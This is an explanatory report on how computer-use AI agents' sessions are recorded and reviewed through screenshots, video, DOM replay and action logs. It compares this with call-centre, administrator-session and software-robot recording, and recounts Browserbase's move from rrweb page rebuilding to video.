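# Screenshots, Screen Recordings and Session Replay as Evidence of What Computer-Use Agents Did

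## How a computer-use agent's session is recorded

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop as a person would, by clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such agents to the public, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out browsers for other people's agents to use. Many of these agents work from pictures of the screen, so a session tends to leave a visual record made up of screenshots and sometimes a video or a log from which software can rebuild the web pages. People use this record to find out what the agent did, often without having watched it work.

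Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one adult ticket to a science museum for Saturday at eleven, for no more than $25. The agent's software opens the museum's site and takes a screenshot. A model receives the screenshot and the request, reasons that the "Tickets" button is at the top right, and returns an instruction to click there. The software performs the click, the site loads a calendar, and the software takes another screenshot. In further rounds, the agent selects Saturday and the eleven o'clock slot, then presses "Pay". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for browser agents in general, in which the agent observes the page, chooses an action, applies it to the live page and observes again, until the task is complete or it can make no more progress.

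Each round can leave behind an image, the model's stated reasoning, and an entry for the action (a click at certain coordinates, or some typed text, with the time). The ordered record of one run is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where s is a screenshot, a is an action and T is the number of actions. The museum errand takes four clicks, so it yields five screenshots, from the home page (s₀) to whatever the site displays after payment (s₄). The notation leaves out the reasoning, which a product may or may not store. It also leaves out everything that happens at the museum's end. The booking in the museum's database, the charge on the card and the ticket in the user's inbox are persisted state, meaning what remains stored after the session whether or not the screen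 ever displayed it.

### Before the click and after it

A pre-action frame is a screenshot taken just before an action. It helps explain the agent's choice because it is the image the model worked from. If the calendar already showed Saturday greyed out, for example, the agent could have noticed. Showing what the action did requires a post-action frame, taken afterwards. In the errand above, the middle screenshots serve as both. The basket page, s₃, shows the effect of choosing the slot and is also the image the model was given before pressing "Pay". Only s₄ can show the result of the payment, so software that stops saving images once the agent issues its last action loses the frame the buyer cares about most.

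Even a frame captured before an action shows only roughly what the agent acted on. The page stays live while the model reasons, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this can take seconds, long enough for a layout or a price to change. Some agents also don't use images. They read the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements) or the accessibility tree (a structured list of what is on the screen, mainly for assistive software such as screen readers). Others combine text and images. If an agent picked its target from the accessibility tree, the screenshot saved with the click shows what a person would have seen, which may not be what the model used.

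A post-action frame can show an effect only if the site displays one and the page has finished loading. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, tells users of ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature from November 2026, that approving a purchase does not by itself confirm an order and that they should check the merchant's confirmation. Similarly, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to its Codex app, notes that changes an agent makes through a desktop program may not appear in the app's review pane until the files are on disk and the project tracks them.

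### The kinds of record and who makes them

Screenshots are one kind of record among several. The table sets out the usual arrangement, though products mix these freely.

| Record | What it holds | When | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step stills | An image of the window or screen | Once or more per round of the loop | The agent's own software |
| Continuous video | The moving image, including the time between steps | Throughout the session | The browser host, or a screen recorder on the computer |
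| DOM replay | A log of changes to the page's elements, from which a player rebuilds the page | Whenever the page changes | The browser host, or a script in the page |
| Accessibility tree | Names, roles and values of the elements on the screen | Usually once per round, if the software saves it at all | The browser or operating system builds it; the agent's software stores it |
| Action log | Clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, with times and often targets | At each action | The agent's software or the browser host |
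| Live view | The agent's screen as it works | During the session only | The product or the browser host |

The stills cost little to make, since the model needs them anyway. A live view leaves nothing behind unless someone also records it.

On a desktop, the operating system mostly grants or refuses permission. According to OpenAI's Codex guide, macOS prompts the user for two separate permissions, Screen Recording so that the agent can see an app and Accessibility so that it can click and type. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says that a single "debugger" permission in Chrome covers both, letting Claude press buttons, enter text and take screenshots.

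A company that hosts the browser can record much more than the agent's software needs. *Session Recording and Replay* covers the browser in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The customer must turn on recording when creating the browser and name a storage location. The service then logs DOM changes, clicks, scrolls, form entries, console messages, network requests, and events from the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which outside software uses to control the browser. During the session, an operator can open a live view, take control from the automation and hand it back.

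AWS describes that live view as a real-time video stream, but it stores the session as a set of compressed text files. The "Video Player" in its console apparently plays back pages rebuilt from the logged changes. If so, a replay is a different kind of record from the live view. Rebuilt pages do not always match what was on the screen, which is why Browserbase, another browser host, moved to video. A host's log still has one clear advantage over the agent's own account in that it comes from separate software. A reviewer can compare the two and find, for example, that the model chose Saturday in its reasoning but the host logged a click on Sunday.

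### What users can watch, reopen and delete

OpenAI's clearest rules on screenshots cover a product it has withdrawn, ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode gave the model a virtual browser, and tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. By August, OpenAI had revised that document to say that agent mode was no longer available and to send users to ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer tasks. ChatGPT Work can use a cloud browser on a remote machine. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also lists plugins for desktop apps, for a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, and for the user's own Chrome.

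Anthropic's Claude can similarly work in a browser built into the Claude Desktop app, in the user's own Chrome through an extension, or directly on the desktop. All three are available from Claude Cowork, Claude's mode for multi-step tasks.

How much a user can watch depends on where the agent works. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude's browser opens in a side panel next to the task, where the user can watch it click, type and fill in forms. ChatGPT's desktop app has a similar browser, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* stresses that the user and the model can see the same page. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user follows progress in the conversation, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says users can start a task and shut their computer. Since late September, OpenAI has also offered "dots", always-on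 agents that have their own cloud computer and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), can bring results back for review.

Desktop agents also increasingly work out of sight, which makes the records the product keeps more important. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default so that the user can do something else, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Codex has an optional feature that lets it work after a Mac locks. While the desktop is temporarily unlocked, the feature covers every display so that nobody in the room can see the desktop.

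Both companies' products let the user reopen a saved conversation, and neither company describes a continuous video of the session. Agent mode kept chats, browsing history and screenshots together in the conversation history. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in and that whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Users can reopen saved side panel sessions from their history on another device, but Anthropic does not specify whether a reopened session displays every screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork users can share individual documents and other "artifacts" they create in a session, but not the session itself. Anyone who wanted to show a bank what Claude had done would probably have to make their own copies.

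Retention periods vary by product. OpenAI kept agent-mode screenshots until the user deleted the chat, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. When a user deletes a Cowork task, it disappears from their history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. OpenAI gives no retention period for screenshots from the cloud browser. It refers users to their ChatGPT data-control settings, which govern information from the websites the agent uses.

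When Claude works in the mode that approves actions automatically, which is the default in the Cowork side panel, an automated check reviews actions before they run. The check has access to the most recent screenshot, and Anthropic may store a second copy of that image when it logs the review. Anthropic does not state how long it keeps this copy or whether deleting the task removes it.

In agent mode, which has since been withdrawn, ChatGPT took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, to protect passwords and other sensitive entries. The cloud browser also lets a user take control, through a link, but OpenAI does not say whether screenshots stop then. It does say that a username and password entered in the secure sign-in form go directly to the remote browser, that the model does not see them, and that ChatGPT does not store them. It makes no comparable statement about other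 entries, such as a card number typed into the museum's checkout page. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer was sometimes asked to take over but could not, because the interface had frozen.

When Claude works in Chrome or on the desktop, there may be no clear handover between agent and user because they share one machine. Claude generally waits while the user is typing, and the user can stop it at any point, but Anthropic does not promise that screenshots stop in the meantime. It advises users to keep private material out of view by closing sensitive files and apps, not opening the side panel over confidential pages, and using a separate browser profile. It also offers an integration with the password manager 1Password, which fills in logins directly and keeps them out of the model's context.

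### What people want a record for

The pre-action frames, the reasoning and the action log help a developer find out why an agent bought the wrong ticket. Gaps in these records are tolerable because the developer can often run the task again. The search can still be slow because, as Rosset and colleagues observe, a failure may appear only briefly, in one screenshot deep in a long run. On the museum's site, the sign might be a line of small print marking the eleven o'clock slot as members only.

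A user deciding whether to accept an agent's work does not much care how the agent did it. Rosset and colleagues therefore score process (how well the agent carried out the steps) separately from outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done). If the museum has sold out for Saturday, the agent may do everything right and still not get the user a ticket. If the agent buys the ticket but also adds an annual membership the user did not ask for, Rosset and colleagues would almost always count the outcome as a failure.

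The reviewer who makes this decision, whether a person or another AI model, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed run that the reviewer accepts as a success. For example, the reviewer approves a run because the last screenshot reads "Thank you for your order", but the ticket is for Sunday. A false negative is a successful run that the reviewer rejects. For example, the last screenshot might show a page still loading, so the reviewer marks the run as failed even though the museum has issued the ticket, and the user buys a second one. "Positive" here means "judged successful", whereas in medical tests and fault alarms a positive result usually means that something is wrong.

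Settling a dispute requires more of a record than any other use. Suppose the ticket is non-refundable, the user insists that the agent chose the wrong day, and the museum says the user did. The person deciding the dispute was not present and has reason to trust neither side, so they need to know who had control at each moment, whether the record is complete, and whether anyone could have altered it. Features that protect privacy can make this harder to establish. Agent mode's pause in capture kept the card number out of the screenshots, but it also left no picture of the minute in which the user might have pressed "Pay".

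Employers had even less evidence. Agent-mode conversations appeared in the logs of OpenAI's Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve their ChatGPT records, but the agent's individual actions and reasoning did not. OpenAI allowed authorised staff to open screenshots to handle legal matters, so the images could in principle have become available in a dispute, unless the user had deleted the chat, which also deleted the screenshots.

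## Recording office workers, software robots and Copilot Studio agents

Employers were recording screens long before AI agents used them. Call centres record what their staff say and often what is on their screens, IT departments record people who log in with administrator rights, and companies that run software robots keep screenshots of failed runs. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, now offers similar recording for computer-use agents. The older practices, especially those of call centres, give some idea of how much of this material people review and what they find.

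### Call centres

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has unusually well-documented call centres because a watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), audits them and publishes the results. The IRS staff manual *Contact Recording* (2009) describes a system that recorded every call in full and captured activity on the employee's screen, giving managers an "instant replay". A later IRS privacy assessment (2025) describes recording every call but only "a significant sampling of screens". Screen recordings can reveal mistakes that the audio doesn't, such as when an employee is polite and fluent but is reading from the wrong taxpayer's account.

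Recording starts whether or not anything goes wrong. Managers later select recordings to evaluate their own staff, and a central quality group draws a statistical sample to measure the service as a whole. According to TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment* (2019), IRS employees answered 25.3 million calls in fiscal year 2018. The central group evaluated 23,793 calls, or about one in every thousand answered.

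Private call centres seem to review more. Qualtrics' *What is call center monitoring and why is it important?* gives 1–3% as the typical share. Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* gives 2–3%, but adds that manual review often covers less than 1% in the deployments Webex sees. Both companies promote software that analyses every call, so they have an interest in making human review look inadequate. Even a small share of all calls can be enough to estimate an error rate, as 23,793 randomly chosen calls are, but reviewing so small a share is a poor way to find one particular bad call.

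Most of the reviewers are supervisors. ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), a survey of 215 managers and directors of UK contact centres, reports that team leaders and managers evaluate calls in the large majority of centres. Among large operations, 78% also have a dedicated quality team. Nearly all centres (96%) record calls, and two-thirds of those record every call, but 90% of respondents said a lack of time to analyse and use the data was a problem.

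Reviewers do find faults in recorded work. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls that the IRS recorded on certain lines over three months, and judged the service poor in 52. The most common problems were calls that ended early or never reached the colleague the caller was promised (22) and long holds (20). In 14 calls, the employee gave inaccurate information.

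A recording doesn't always show what caused a fault, though. An earlier review, TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025), followed nearly 250 complaints from taxpayers, some of whom said that employees had hung up on them. Of the 831 recordings that TIGTA's evaluators heard, 128 were of calls that dropped or disconnected, usually while the taxpayer was on hold. The evaluators could not tell whether the employee, the taxpayer or the phone system had ended the call, and IRS management had no system for tracking the causes.

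Reviewers also sometimes misjudge what they hear. TIGTA rechecked 227 calls that the IRS's central group had scored in 2018 and found that the group had misjudged the accuracy of 13. The group's error rate was 4.3% for calls about tax accounts and 7.2% for calls about tax law. The IRS reported that its employees got 3.9% of account calls and 4.6% of tax law calls wrong that year, so the reviewers made mistakes about as often as the employees they were scoring.

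Managers working from checklists had done worse. *Improved Internal Controls and Contact Recording Are Needed*, an older audit of the IRS's walk-in offices, found errors affecting the accuracy score in 21% of 11,839 checklists. The two audits measured different things in different offices, so the gap can't all be credited to recording.

Finding a fault also did little to stop it recurring. TIGTA's 2026 audit reviewed the IRS's own quality reports from October 2020 to July 2025 and found the same problems throughout, including bad transfers, incomplete research and discourtesy. Managers had responded with tutorial videos, job aids and workshops, but nobody had to check whether the training took place or worked. IRS management also blamed high staff turnover for the repeated problems.

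### Administrators' sessions

A privileged session is the use of an account with unusual powers, such as the right to change a company's servers or read its databases. Using such an account triggers the recording. skills.sh's *Implementing Privileged Session Monitoring*, a third-party guide to software from the security company CyberArk, describes a setup in which administrators always connect to the machine they are working on through an intermediary server, which can record everyone who connects through it. The guide estimates that recording a Windows remote desktop session takes 50–250 kilobytes a minute, so an eight-hour day would take at most about 120 megabytes.

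The usual audience for these recordings is an auditor. Quest's *PAM Essentials for Auditors* describes a rival product that shows auditors and administrators a list of sessions, with the date, time, length, user, account and machine for each. The list also has a link to download each recording if the customer has enabled it. An audit can also be the reason a company records sessions. CyberArk describes a Fortune 500 company that made more use of session management after an audit finding.

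It is hard to find published figures on how many of these recordings anyone watches or what viewers catch. The list is useful even if nobody watches the videos, because it links each session to a person and a time. An investigator who knows when a database disappeared can go straight to the right recording.

### Software robots

Robotic process automation (RPA) software runs a fixed script through the ordinary user interface, for example to copy invoice totals from emails into an accounting program. One large vendor, UiPath, lets customers record robots that run unattended. UiPath's older documentation describes only screenshots of failed jobs. The current version, *About Recording*, adds video, which is off by default. A customer who turns it on can save video of failed jobs only, of jobs in which an item from a work queue failed (such as one invoice in a batch), or of every job.

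In each case, the video covers only the last three minutes. The screenshot option starts 40 seconds before the failure and takes a picture every half second, or about 80 images. Customers can increase this to two minutes and four pictures a second. UiPath advises recording every job only for a short period, to investigate odd behaviour, and then returning to recording only failed jobs to save bandwidth and storage.

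The videos go to Orchestrator, UiPath's management console, where business customers can watch them for 14 days after a failed job and 7 days after a successful one. Screenshots stay in UiPath's storage for 30 days. The player lists the robot's log entries next to the video, and clicking an entry jumps to that moment. Viewing, creating and deleting recordings each require a permission.

These recordings help a developer find out why a script stopped, but they are less useful for other questions. If the robot typed a wrong total ten minutes before crashing, the video starts too late to show it. If the robot typed a wrong total and then finished normally, the failures-only setting saves no video. When a job pauses, perhaps to wait for someone's approval, and later resumes, the video omits everything before the pause.

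### What Copilot Studio records

Copilot Studio keeps much more of each run. A reviewer can select a run in a computer-use agent's Activity section to see a transcript with the agent's reasoning and a screenshot for each action. By default, Copilot Studio also stores more detailed logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications. With these logs, selecting a computer-use action opens a panel with a session replay, which is a series of screenshots with navigation controls, not a video.

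The same panel lists each action's type, screen coordinates and time, along with the user context it ran in. If an agent has been entering invoices and a supplier complains of being paid twice, the reviewer can look for two clicks on "Submit", check from the coordinates that both landed on the button, and read the transcript to see why the agent clicked again. Microsoft does not specify whether the screenshot for a step was taken before or after the action.

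A summary gives the instructions and inputs, the duration, the number of actions and their average time, the number of screenshots, and the machine and login the agent used. Other parts of the panel list the websites and desktop programs the agent accessed and the credentials it used (presumably by name, without the password). This is close to what an auditor gets for a privileged session. A reviewer could quickly see if an invoice agent had logged in to the payroll system, without having to page through the screenshots.

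The summary also counts how often the agent escalated to a human. A supervisor with hundreds of runs could use that number to decide which ones to open, but an agent that didn't notice its mistake would have had no reason to escalate.

The detailed logs last seven days by default. An administrator can set a fixed period of up to 33,554,432 minutes (nearly 64 years) or keep the logs forever. A week is short for the invoice example, since the supplier might not notice the second payment until the end of the month. For comparison, the IRS keeps call recordings for 60 days even if nobody reviews them. Reviewers can export a session's log to study offline, and an organisation can send audit logs of computer-use runs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service.

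Administrators control storage, detail and retention from the Power Platform admin center. Microsoft's monitoring instructions do not list the roles that may open a replay. The logs are in Dataverse tables, and Dataverse controls access through security roles, so who can open a replay probably depends on how each organisation has assigned those roles.

### Reviewing a run that has no script

Someone reviewing a software robot's run knows what should have happened because the script specifies it. Any departure from the script is suspect, and the robot tends to stop soon after something unexpected appears, so three minutes of video can be enough. A computer-use agent may instead close an unexpected dialog box, try another menu, carry on for fifty more steps and report success. Saving only runs reported as failures would then discard the false successes that a reviewer needs to find.

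There is also no single correct path to compare the agent's against. For *OPENCUA*, an open project for training computer-use agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 recorded tasks. They had to list several acceptable actions for each step because people reasonably do the same thing in different ways. Results also vary between runs. Their largest model succeeded on 44–46% of the tasks in a standard desktop benchmark each time they ran it, but over three runs it succeeded at least once on 53%. Some tasks therefore succeeded in one run and failed in another, so a recording of one success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the same task again.

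Reviewers might do better to compare the methods used to do a task than the individual clicks. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, label recorded actions at four levels, from the physical input up to the user's goal. Pressing Ctrl+S and clicking a "Save" button get different labels at the lowest level, but both are labeled as saving further up. The labels matched those of human annotators for 77–87% of actions, depending on the kind of label, so a reviewer relying on them can expect some false leads.

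The same researchers found that agents resembled people more in their methods than in their individual inputs. They also found that agents made corrections, recovered from problems and asked for help less often than people did. If Copilot Studio's agents behave similarly, a low escalation count is not very reassuring.

Reviewing an agent's recording also serves a different purpose from reviewing an employee's. In a call centre, the recording can affect someone's job. The IRS (2019) lets employees listen to recordings and respond to them in feedback sessions, and an employee who disputes the resulting evaluation can file a grievance or go to court. Nobody can discipline an agent, and playing back its mistakes won't improve its next run, so somebody has to rewrite its instructions, narrow its access or require approval before certain steps. A good correction to the instructions applies to every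 later run, whereas an employee's training is lost when they leave. But as the IRS's quality reports show, someone still has to check that the correction worked.

### Recording people to train agents

Recordings do train agents in a more literal sense when models learn from them. Wang and colleagues built AgentNet Tool to collect such recordings. It runs in the background on a volunteer's or paid worker's own computer while they do a task, and records video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree. A browser plugin also captures the HTML of web pages. The person can then review each action with a short video clip before submitting the recording.

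A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, so the software merges them into clicks, drags, scrolls and typed text. It then pairs each action with a frame from just before it. For clicks, it goes back to before the mouse began to move and takes the last frame that looked different. This makes sense for training, because a later frame might show the pointer already on the right button and give the model the answer. But the earlier frame would be risky as evidence of what the person saw, because a price or a warning could have changed while the mouse was moving, a change the full video would show.

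Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps. Staff checked every task by hand, rated it for clarity, diversity and complexity, and rejected the weak ones. They accepted demonstrations that contained mistakes, because the researchers wanted models to learn to notice and correct errors. Collecting the tasks took six months and cost about $20,000. Full review is feasible for a purpose-built collection of that size, but not for 25 million phone calls.

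### Passwords, personal data and other people's messages

A screen recording captures everything on the screen. The IRS acknowledges that its videos include any personal information an employee displays, such as Social Security numbers, and that its recording software cannot alter the file afterwards. The program that displays a number would have to hide it. DOM replay is more flexible because the recorder can mask a form field before storing it.

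Verint's *Call Recording Software for Contact Centers* describes another approach, in which customers set rules that exclude certain calls or pause recording at sensitive moments. This leaves a gap in the record like the one in ChatGPT's agent mode, and whoever writes the rules must know in advance when sensitive moments will occur. That is manageable when staff always take payments on the same page, but an agent that takes its own route to a different payment page may not trigger the rule.

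Keystroke logs put passwords at greater risk than screenshots do, because a log can hold the password itself, while most password fields display only dots. AgentNet Tool records both. Wang and colleagues therefore required signed consent, prohibited participants from recording private information, and received no data until the participant had a chance to review it and chose to upload it. Their staff and OpenAI's GPT-4o model then looked for private material, with GPT-4o rating each task's sensitivity from "None" to "High". GPT-4o sometimes chose "High" merely because a password field was visible, even if it was empty. Human reviewers were often more precise, but slower and not always consistent with one another.

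The researchers could reject any task that contained private information, but a company whose agent handles real invoices or patient records cannot. In Copilot Studio, it also can't rely on the "Data without screenshots" setting to keep screenshots out of storage, because that setting applies only to the detailed logs. Transcripts include screenshots regardless, and Microsoft's setup steps for the detailed logs include allowing Dataverse to save transcripts. An administrator who chose the setting to keep customers' data out of storage could easily assume that no screenshots were being saved.

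People who aren't involved in the agent's task have the least protection. Callers to the IRS hear a message that their call may be recorded, and can ask the employee to turn recording off. But a colleague whose chat message pops up as an agent takes a screenshot gets no warning and has no say, and the computer owner's consent doesn't cover them. The simplest remedy is to run the agent under a separate account, on a machine with no personal email or chat.

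Access limits reduce how many people see such material, but they don't remove it. The IRS encrypts its recordings, requires a manager's approval for access, and logs who searches for or plays a recording. UiPath's permissions apply only to video in Orchestrator, and a viewer can download a copy and keep it indefinitely. UiPath also says it may still use the information for analysis after the customer loses access to the video, depending on the customer's agreement.

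Deleting recordings gives firmer protection but destroys evidence. The IRS compromises by deleting unreviewed recordings within 60 days and keeping those used in evaluations for 18 months, which gives an employee time to challenge a bad review. Copilot Studio applies one retention setting to all the detailed logs, so a company that wants to keep a disputed run for longer would have to export it before the week is up.

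## Browserbase's move from rebuilt web pages to video

Copilot Studio and UiPath save pictures of the screen. Browserbase rents cloud browsers to agent developers. Until January 2026, it relied on DOM replay, which rebuilds web pages instead of saving pictures of them. It then switched to video because customers had stopped trusting the rebuilt pages. Three months later Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company with a competing browser service, launched session recording based on the same library that Browserbase was abandoning.

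### How rrweb rebuilds a page

That library is rrweb, short for "record and replay the web", and most DOM replay depends on it. rrweb's list of users includes Sentry, PostHog, Datadog and Mixpanel, which sell tools for seeing how people use a website and where they run into problems.

rrweb copies the whole page once and then logs only what changes. According to *how does hotjar record your screen* (2024), the crudest alternative, copying the page's HTML every second or so, misses some changes, records others late, and wastes processing power, bandwidth and storage.

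For the first copy, or snapshot, rrweb goes through the DOM and numbers every element and piece of text. rrweb's design document *Serialization* lists some adjustments it makes. Text typed into a box isn't part of the page's HTML, so rrweb reads it separately and stores it with the box. It copies in the page's style rules, expands partial web addresses into full ones, and replaces every script with an inert placeholder. By default, it does not save the content of images.

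After that, a browser feature called MutationObserver notifies rrweb whenever an element, its text or its attributes change. rrweb logs each change with the time, along with mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing. The entry for a click identifies the element only by its number, so if "Submit" is element 57, the log records a click on 57.

Playback happens in the viewer's browser. *How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, explains that the player rebuilds the first snapshot and then applies the logged changes one by one at their original intervals. If the viewer jumps to minute ten, the player applies everything from the first ten minutes at once and continues from there. yz-yu also describes a few tricks for making the result look right, such as simulating how a button changes when the pointer is over it.

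According to *how does session replay work part4*, the player puts the rebuilt page in a sandboxed frame that blocks scripts, pop-ups and form submissions. Replaying a click on "Submit" therefore doesn't submit the form. The player can draw an animation to mark the click, and it uses the log to show what the page did next.

Each logged change builds on the ones before it, so a player can't start from the middle of a log without a full snapshot. A developer who wants to keep only what happened just before an error, as UiPath does with its three minutes of video, has to set rrweb to take new full snapshots at intervals. According to rrweb's guide, a snapshot every 200 events lets the developer keep the last 200 to 400 events.

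### Why developers chose it

DOM logs are small. Datadog's recorder, which is built on rrweb, sends less than 100 kilobytes a minute over the network, according to Datadog's *Session Replay*. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, reports an average of 100 kilobytes of storage a minute, with much more for pages that change constantly. At 100 kilobytes a minute, a six-minute session takes up 0.6 megabytes and a six-hour session takes up 36 megabytes. The estimate of 50–250 kilobytes a minute for CyberArk's recordings suggests that video of a quiet screen can also be small.

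In *TEC*, Zhang and Liu (2026) chose rrweb, partly because of storage, to record 46 people searching the web for answers to 58 questions. The recordings cover 41,229 web pages. When participants got an answer wrong, they watched a replay of their own browsing, explained what had gone wrong and planned their next attempt. The study collected 2,946 of these explanations, so the replays were at least usable for this purpose. But the participants had just seen the real pages and could fill in a missing map or video from memory, which someone reviewing an agent's session can't do.

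A DOM log also stores a page's text as text, so a developer can search thousands of sessions for "card declined" without extracting words from images. The developer can also check whether a button was disabled when the agent clicked it. When Cloudflare launched its recordings, it said it would next let developers inspect the DOM and console output at any point in a session (*Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings*, 2026).

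DOM replay also avoids encoding video, which can disturb the session. Kernel, another browser host, reports in *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* that it ran a browser, a live view and a video recorder together on machines without graphics processors. At 1080p, the browser slowed down and the recordings dropped frames, so Kernel settled for a fixed resolution and a capped frame rate. An agent in a slowed browser might click before a page has finished loading, so recording the session could help cause a failure.

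### What went wrong at Browserbase

Dhami (2026) writes in *This week we fixed the worst part of Browserbase* that session replay had long been the company's weakest feature and that customers who tried it got confused or frustrated. Browserbase's experience was very different from the replays with "perfect visual accuracy" promised in *What is rrweb?* (2025), an introduction for developers.

Some of the trouble came from frames. A frame, or iframe, is a web page embedded in another, and sites often use them for payment forms, maps and adverts. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading a frame from another site. Dhami reports replays in which large sections of the page were missing. Canvas elements, which scripts paint on directly, cause a similar problem because the DOM contains the canvas but not the picture on it. Video players and 3D graphics were also unreliable or invisible.

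Research from outside Browserbase describes the same gaps. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of how web agents can read pages, reports that DOM snapshots in general miss frames from other sites and the contents of canvases, while screenshots capture whatever part of them is visible.

Some of the gaps also come from rrweb's default settings. rrweb can record canvases and frames from other sites, but only if a developer turns those options on. To record a frame from another site, rrweb must also run inside that frame. Replaying a canvas requires removing the sealed frame's protection, which rrweb labels unsafe. A host that controls the whole browser could perhaps have closed more of the gaps than an ordinary website can. Dhami doesn't say which options Browserbase tried.

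Another complaint was that old sessions could display new data. Dhami's examples are a weather widget, a clock and a response from a remote service, any of which might show today's values when someone replays last week's session. This is a little puzzling, since rrweb disables the page's scripts and takes text from the log. The problem is easier to explain for images. If the recorder saved only an image's address, the player has to fetch the image again, and the site may have changed it. Datadog warns customers that fonts and images can fail to appear because they no longer exist. Storing copies prevents this. Fullstory saves the images and style sheets it can reach so that old sessions keep their original look, according to its article *Why can't I see images and CSS in playback?*

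Web archives have a related problem on a larger scale. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) examines archived copies of CNN's home page in which the page came from one date and its lead story from another. Unlike the rebuilt pages in session replay, archived pages run scripts, which request whatever data the archive has. But a reader would find the error just as hard to notice, because each part of the page is genuine.

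Dhami's most serious complaint is that replays often looked correct at first glance when they weren't. For example, an agent might click "Pay" four times because a frame from the payment company shows "Card declined, please try again". If the replay leaves that frame blank, a reviewer sees the agent clicking for no apparent reason, and a developer might spend a day fixing an agent that had behaved sensibly.

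This account comes from Browserbase, which published it to promote the replacement and gives no count of how many replays were wrong. Its documentation for the old system, *Session recording (rrweb)*, supports parts of the account. It states that rebuilt pages "may not always be fully accurate", that they covered only the main tab, and that some sites, including OpenTable and Salesforce, might block them. Kernel also considered tools like rrweb unreliable and chose video, though it too was promoting its own product. It is well established that parts of pages go missing from the replays, but not how often this misled anyone.

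### Recording the screen instead

The new system uses a function of the Chrome DevTools Protocol that takes a picture of the visible part of the page whenever, in Dhami's words, the screen meaningfully changes. A page that stays still for ten seconds therefore produces no new pictures, while an animated page produces many. Each picture has a timestamp precise to a fraction of a second.

The pictures are lossless PNG files, which are larger than JPEGs but take less work to produce, leaving the browser free for the agent's task. The browser sends them immediately to other machines, which turn them into video. The video uses H.264, a format that normally discards some detail, so a reviewer may still be unable to see every small decimal point.

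The system divides the session into ten-second segments and encodes each one separately. The encoding software, ffmpeg, treats every segment as if it started at zero, so Browserbase overwrites the timing fields in each finished file to make the segments play in order.

The point of the segments is speed. For one tab, the numbers are:

- six minutes: 360 seconds ÷ 10 = 36 segments
- six hours: 21,600 seconds ÷ 10 = 2,160 segments

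If each segment took five seconds to encode (an invented figure), one machine would need three minutes for the short session and three hours for the long one. With a machine for every segment, both would be ready in about five seconds. Dhami therefore says the two take roughly the same time to become playable, "assuming enough workers". The long session still needs 60 times as much computing, and with only 36 machines it would take five minutes.

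The recorder can record up to ten tabs at once. Each tab has its own video, but the videos share one timeline, so a reviewer can switch tabs and stay at the same moment. This helps when an agent copies a figure from an invoice in one tab into a form in another. According to Browserbase's *Session replay*, any tab opened while ten are already being recorded won't appear in the replay.

The switch also removed recording code from the customer's pages. rrweb has to run inside the page it records, where it can compete with the site's own scripts, and Dhami counts its removal as a benefit. Browserbase's *Session Recordings* (2026), which announced the change, calls the new replays deterministic, meaning that the same recording plays back the same way each time. That is plausible for video, but the recording could still be incomplete.

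### Most recordings go unwatched

Dhami estimates that customers replay only about 8% of Browserbase sessions, so encoding every session in full would mean paying to produce a lot of video that nobody watches. The new system can encode roughly the first 30 seconds of each session, so that playback starts at once, and encode the rest only if someone watches. The viewer may have to wait briefly after jumping ahead.

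The saving depends on the length of the session. Take 100 six-minute sessions with one tab each. Encoding everything means 3,600 segments. Encoding on demand means three segments for each session, plus the other 33 for each of the eight that someone watches in full:

(100 × 3) + (8 × 33) = 564 segments, or about 16% of the total

For 100 six-hour sessions, the same calculation gives 17,556 segments instead of 216,000, or about 8%. Both calculations assume that people replay long and short sessions equally often, which may not be true. Browserbase still has to capture and store the pictures for all 100 sessions, because it can't know in advance which eight will be replayed.

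The 8% figure is higher than the 1–3% of calls that vendors say call centres review, but the two aren't really comparable. A call-centre reviewer scores the whole call, whereas a developer might open a replay, watch twenty seconds and leave. The figure also dates from the launch of the new recordings, so it probably reflects how people used the old replays, which they had learned not to trust. Developers presumably open the sessions they already know have failed, so if an agent reports success after doing the wrong thing, its recording is likely to be among the 92% that nobody opens.

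Browserbase keeps recordings for up to 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to download them before then. After that, a request for the recording returns "Replay not found". Sessions that were never recorded return the same message, so a customer can't tell from it whether a recording ever existed.

### Cloudflare keeps rrweb

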